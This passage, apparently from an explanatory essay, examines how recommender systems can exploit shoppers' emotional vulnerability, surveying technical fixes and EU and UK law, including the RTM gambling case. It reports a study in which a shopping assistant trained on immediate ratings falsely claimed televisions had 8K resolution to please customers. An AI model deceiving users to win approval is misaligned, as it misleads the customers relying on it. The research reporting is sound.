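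Applied to the shop, the method would remove the incentive to keep Clara up until two in the morning. Turning one of her calm evenings into a bad one would normally add €0.70 to sales, but the objective would not count that gain. If she arrives exhausted after a double shift, however, the objective would still favor showing her the gadget, so the method complements masking but does not replace it.

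Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Their objective slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations shifted tastes somewhat. Similarly, a feed with no incentive to tire people could still tire them as a side effect of recommending well. The method also requires a causal graph, at least partial observation of the delicate state, and a simulation or strong assumptions to estimate effects over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues add that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

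### Estimating mood to protect people

The opposite approach is to keep a mood estimate when choosing offers but use it only to withhold them. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, developed such a method, RankAid, for people at risk of suicide. It adjusts each film's score after an ordinary recommender has ranked it:

new score = relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value

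Vulnerability runs from 0 to 1, and the adjusted score cannot fall below zero. A language model rated each film's risk and therapeutic value from its description. In simulations, harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten to none once vulnerability reached 0.56. Ranking quality (NDCG) fell from 0.220 to 0.162 at that point and to 0.150 at maximum vulnerability, a loss of about a third that the researchers consider acceptable. They took the vulnerability score as given and tested no people in crisis, so the study doesn't show whether the new list helps anyone.

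In the shop, the gadget earns €0.20 + €1.00 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the visitor is depleted. A penalty of €1.00 × *p* cancels the extra earnings and has the same effect as scoring everyone as calm. A penalty that is too small fails the people whose distress is most obvious. For example, a penalty of €0.60 × *p* would protect visitors who trigger two signals but not those who trigger three, so 51% of depleted visitors would still see the gadget.

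Protective use can also work when averaging does not. If the shop in the €2.00 variant blocks the gadget whenever two or more signals fire, only 3% of the remaining visitors are depleted. The gadget then earns about €0.25 per showing across this group, so the shop would do better to drop it.

These figures depend on strong signals. With an AUROC of 0.57, about the level in the phone studies, a filter that blocked the gadget on the highest-scoring 20% of visits would cover only 26% of visits by depleted customers. Blocking it by mistake would do little harm to calm customers, but most depleted customers would get no protection.

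The greater danger is misuse, because changing a minus sign to a plus would turn the protective formula into a targeting tool. This could also happen unintentionally. If the estimate became an input to a ranking model trained on sales, the model would learn to show the gadget when *p* is high. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) counts such structural features as exploitative design, even when nobody means to exploit anyone. Misuse is also commercially tempting, since Hasan and Bunescu describe mood estimates as a way to make recommendations more engaging. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) presents a system meant to improve wellbeing, but acknowledges the risk of unintended emotional manipulation and calls for consent, transparency and user controls.

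A company could reduce the risk by using the mood estimate only in a separate filter that can remove offers but not add or promote them, and by deleting the estimate after each visit. Outsiders would have to check that the estimate stays within the filter.

### Rewarding purchases people stand by

All these methods try to stop a model from using mood to increase sales. A company could instead change what counts as a success. For example, the shop could credit the model only for purchases that customers still approved of a week later. Of every twelve gadgets that depleted visitors buy, the ten they buy because of their state might then earn no credit. If so, the gadget would be worth €0.20 in both moods, and the model would recommend the household item without needing any mood label or causal graph.

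In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar change on a shopping assistant. They trained language models to advise simulated customers who could not see all the products' features. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer saw how the purchase turned out. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked a feature the customer required, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

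When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three available had it, but the assistant claimed that two did. The version trained on later ratings correctly said that none did. The value of its customers' purchases also rose. Later ratings also produced better results in a study with human participants. The customers were misled by false information rather than their mood, so the experiment supports changing the objective but doesn't test the change on people who buy because they are exhausted.

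A shop would also have to find out which purchases people regret. Returns would miss regret over the gadget, which has no refunds, so a model trained on them would treat it as a product nobody regrets. Surveys miss people who don't answer, and buyers who do answer sometimes defend foolish purchases. If the shop detected only 60% of the regretted gadget purchases, 51% of depleted visitors would still see the gadget, the same result as with the €0.60 penalty.

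A three-day promotion ends before the first weekly survey comes back. Instead of waiting, the company could train a model to predict regret from earlier purchases, but that prediction would be another estimate of vulnerability and could be misused in the same way. A week may also be too short for someone like Omar, who will probably still be depleted when the survey arrives.

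## What the law forbids: the input, the inference or the effect

A law can limit the data a recommender uses, what the company infers from them, or how the resulting offers affect people. Deleting a mood score is usually enough to comply with a rule about inputs, but it makes no difference under a rule about effects if the offers stay the same.

Suppose the imaginary shop operates in the EU and logs only visiting hours, scrolling and purchases. It stores no mood data, and nobody there has tried to estimate any. Its sales model shows the gadget to people who visit late and scroll fast. If those signals are as strong as in the worked example, the model shows the gadget to 64% of depleted visitors and 4% of calm ones.

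### Emotion recognition and the typing log

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, and must meet requirements on data governance, transparency and human oversight.

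What the law forbids therefore depends largely on what counts as biometric. The European Commission's *Recital 14* ties the term to its definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That definition covers technical measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can identify them. The hour of a visit and a list of purchases are not such measurements, but typing rhythm can be. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines apply the workplace ban to systems that infer emotions from keystrokes.

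The definition therefore gives the shop a reason to stop logging how people type. In the worked example, the shop could recover 72% of mood's value with those logs and 57% without them. A regulator might argue that scrolling speed is also a behavioural measurement, but the shop could reply that scrolling speed doesn't identify anyone.

The definition includes intentions as well as emotions, so a model that predicts purchases might be said to infer an intention to buy. That would weaken another defence the shop could raise, that its purpose is to predict sales. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* accepts that the definition's boundaries are not entirely straightforward.

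*Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The exclusion makes sense for accident prevention, but many of the shop's depleted visitors are simply exhausted, and a retailer could argue that a tool built to find them does not recognise emotion.

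### Sensitive facts that behaviour can reveal

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses these categories. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank, points out that the ban applies whatever legal basis the company claims, so a user's consent doesn't lift it.

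The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly enough to include some inferences. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the extra protection applied to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could indirectly disclose sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's records of visits to other websites and apps, it held that the protection applies even if the inference is wrong and the company was not trying to make it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, although the customer might have been buying for someone else.

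After these decisions, a company can't defend itself just by showing that its database has no field for a sensitive fact. But the special categories include data about depression, because it concerns health, and not data about mood in general. The cases might therefore help Omar, whose long purchase history could reveal a lasting illness, but they offer little to Clara, who has had a quarrel. Even Omar would have to persuade a court that his purchases reveal a health condition, rather than just making one slightly more likely.

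The DSA ban is also limited to paid advertising on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. It does not cover a retailer that ranks its own stock, because the retailer is not showing anyone else's advertisements.

The rest of the GDPR still applies to the shop, because any log tied to an identifiable customer is personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. The shop needs a lawful basis for its profiling, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and must process the data fairly. If Clara objects to profiling for direct marketing, the shop must stop. Her right to object covers her whole behavioural profile, so the shop can't avoid it by using proxies, but it protects only customers who object. The GDPR's special transparency duties for automated decisions probably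 don't help her. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that they apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a gadget offer is unlikely to have.

### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

Two of the AI Act's bans concern effects. Both have been in force since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Under *Article 5*, a company may not use an AI system that:

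- deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or
- exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

Each ban requires a material distortion of behaviour that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so the shop could not escape the second ban by showing that its model learned the pattern on its own.

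The other conditions are much harder to meet. A temporary low mood is not on the list of vulnerabilities, though serious debt might count as an economic situation. The manipulation ban has no such list, but it requires a manipulative technique. Choosing which of two honestly described products to show is hard to call manipulative, though a false countdown would be easier.

The harm must also be significant, which would cover a gambler losing their savings but probably not someone buying one unwanted gadget. ThePrint's report on the Commission's guidelines says the banned practices include AI-enabled designs meant to manipulate people into substantial financial commitments. The non-binding guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

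Consumer law sets a lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort what consumers buy, whatever data or technology the trader uses. Authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, but if it is likely to affect a recognisable group made vulnerable by infirmity, age or credulity, they can judge it by its effect on that group.

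The directive also treats it as aggressive to exploit a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgment. This provision comes closest to describing an emotional state, but it applies only if the trader is aware of the circumstance. The shop can say that it deleted its mood score and doesn't know who is upset. Deletion could therefore shield the shop from liability even if its recommender still exploits customers' distress.

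Some consumer rules avoid the problem by regulating the sale itself. EU customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so the gadget's no-refunds condition would not bind them. Of every twelve depleted buyers, the ten who would have refused the gadget when calm could return it without anyone having to prove how they felt. However, the right only helps buyers who act in time, and it does not cover gambling.

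### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to replace the 2005 directive. The proposal acknowledges that the old framework predates personalisation and the data economy. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. If they adopt it as proposed, the Act will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

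According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, an earlier Commission working paper listed advertisements that exploit emotional states or financial stress among its examples of unfair personalisation. The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The proposed article on advertising omits that ban, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, and covers only profiling of minors and profiling with special categories of data.

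A separate article would forbid harmful personalised prices when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to check, so the rule would favour those that avoid checking. In the shop, a late visitor who scrolls fast has an 80% chance of being depleted, but nobody there has calculated this. The article would not cover the shop's gadget anyway, because the shop changes which product it shows without changing the price.

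The proposal also changes the definition of a vulnerable consumer. It adds any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment, alongside disability, age and credulity. This could cover a bereavement, and perhaps a gambler's losing streak, but probably not an ordinary bad day. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the new test in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, arguing that exhaustion, loneliness or emotional distress can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

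The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warns that consumer rules built on categories of vulnerability, such as health, could conflict with existing privacy safeguards. The objection has some merit, since a company can't treat distressed customers differently without estimating who they are. But it is weaker against a rule about outcomes, which doesn't require a company to sort its customers in advance.

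The proposal contains one such rule, which would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that consumer or privacy law covers. The new version mentions neither types of data nor the trader's knowledge, so it best fits a shop that relies on proxies. The shop would probably argue that ranking products is not interface design. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

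For feeds that keep people up late, the proposal mostly requires an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. An off switch does little to protect someone who is already too tired to stop. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether it is coherent enough to protect people effectively.

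### A problem gambler's consent

The most closely argued case on profiling and vulnerability comes from England. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, had a gambling problem that he overcame by early 2019. In the two years before that, Sky Betting and Gaming profiled him and sent him targeted marketing. He sued under data protection and electronic privacy law, arguing that the marketing had fed his compulsion and increased his losses. In September 2024, the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, reprimanded one of the companies behind the service for placing cookies unlawfully, according to Slaughter and May.

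The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) records that RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. Marketing began that July, after the company recorded that he had opted in, which he did not remember doing. In March 2018 the company began asking customers to consent again. They had to scroll through the terms and a privacy notice, tick boxes under each, and then choose whether to receive marketing. The company's records showed that on 6 April RTM ticked every box and kept the marketing on. He said he had not read the notice, and that if he ticked anything it was to make the text go away.

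In January 2025, the High Court ruled that RTM's consent was ineffective and that the company's marketing to him, and its use of cookies to support that marketing, had been unlawful. Mrs Justice Collins Rice thought the company could rely on its 2018 consent process for most customers. But she held that when someone challenges their consent, the company must prove that that person either understood what they were agreeing to or freely chose not to find out. RTM had done neither, because his clicks were bound up with his craving to gamble. She described the decision as perhaps a fine balance.

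The Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, with the other two judges agreeing, held that consent is an outward act. A company has to show that the person signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Courts judge this from what passed between the company and the person and from the general nature of their relationship, and the person's individual vulnerability is not relevant.

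His main practical reason was that no company could comply with the High Court's test, because some customers would have a compulsion the company could not know about, however good its process. Businesses that sell alcohol would face the same problem, as would a company whose customer clicked because a blackmailer told them to. He thought that if gambling regulation leaves problem gamblers exposed, closing the gap is the legislature's job. He also found the trial unfair because the High Court had decided the case on a theory that RTM had never advanced and that the company had no proper chance to answer.

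The court also rejected a compromise suggested by both the company and the Information Commissioner, under which a customer's vulnerability would matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. This would have meant investigating both the customer's and the company's state of mind, and could have required the company to prove that it did not know.

The appeal also showed the limits of rules about single inputs. According to the company's evidence, it built customers' profiles mainly from their transactions and did not use cookie data for the direct marketing RTM complained about. On that evidence, refusing cookies would have left most of his profile intact.

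In *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, Lopez (2026) calls the ruling the first appellate authority on the meaning of consent in UK data protection law. Her firm acted for Sky Betting.

### What the ruling leaves open

Lord Justice Warby suggested other ways to protect vulnerable customers, in remarks that do not bind later courts. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, a ticked box might no longer be unambiguous consent. It might also be unfair to process someone's data when the company "knew or should have known" that something had overridden their will or compromised their ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's codes for protecting vulnerable people.

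The law firm Lewis Silkin reads this as a warning that marketing to someone who shows behavioural signs of problem gambling could be unfair even with valid consent. The company had already accepted that a gambling business can't rely on its legitimate interests to justify marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler.

The court sent the case back to the High Court and asked for further argument about which issues remained. RTM's claim of unfair processing is still undecided, and so is his claim that the company's data revealed a gambling addiction and were therefore special category data. The second claim directly concerns inference, because he argues that ordinary betting records can disclose a mental health condition.

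Gamblers have had little success outside privacy law. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed a case brought by Gibson, a former Betfair customer, who argued that the company knew or should have known about his gambling problem. His claims included negligence and breach of statutory duty (3VB, *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute*). Clifford Chance (2025) concludes from the case that gambling companies owe customers no general duty of care, but must intervene when they know or should know of problem gambling.

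### What a claimant would have to prove

| Rule | Does having no mood field help the shop? | What the other side would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, emotion recognition | Yes, if the remaining data are not biometric | The system is meant to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as typing |
| DSA, sensitive advertising | Only partly | A platform profiled people for advertising with data that reveal, for example, their health |
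| AI Act, exploiting vulnerability | No | A listed vulnerability, distorted behaviour and significant harm |
| 2005 directive, aggressive practices | Yes, if the shop is unaware of the customer's state | A grave circumstance that the trader knew about and exploited |
| GDPR, fairness (as suggested in RTM's case) | Only partly | The company knew or should have known that the person could not choose freely |
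| Digital Fairness Act, interfaces (proposed) | No | The interface was likely to manipulate people or distort what they buy |

The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters a great deal. If a claimant has to prove actual knowledge, a company is safer when it never studies its customers' distress, as when DraftKings shelved its model for predicting problem gambling. If the claimant only has to prove that the company should have known, the logs can serve as evidence. A shop that could identify depleted visitors with 80% probability from its ordinary records, and whose model already uses those records, would struggle to argue that it could not have known. The claimant's argument would fail if the signals were as weak as those in most of the phone studies, but the shop would then also be doing much less targeting.

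Clara would still need evidence about herself. She can request the data the shop holds on her and, if she had kept a diary, could compare the offers she received on good and bad evenings. She could not see what the shop would have shown her had she been calm. It may be easier to prove that her mood caused the purchase. In the worked example, ten of every twelve depleted buyers (83%) would have refused the gadget on a calmer day, and English civil courts generally require only that something be more likely than not. But a court might hesitate to decide her case on an average, and her loss would be the price of one gadget.

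A regulator is better placed because it can demand the logs and compare thousands of customers. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national authority, so Clara would not have to sue. The authority would still need some measure of mood, such as a survey of volunteers, to show that the offers changed with it.

The SAFE Bet Act, a bill in the US Congress, would avoid most of these questions for sports betting by banning bookmakers from using AI to track an individual's bets or to create promotions aimed at one person. Nobody would have to prove what a customer felt or what the company knew. But the ban would also end personalised offers to people who bet calmly and within their means, and a similar rule for shops would prohibit most of what recommenders do.
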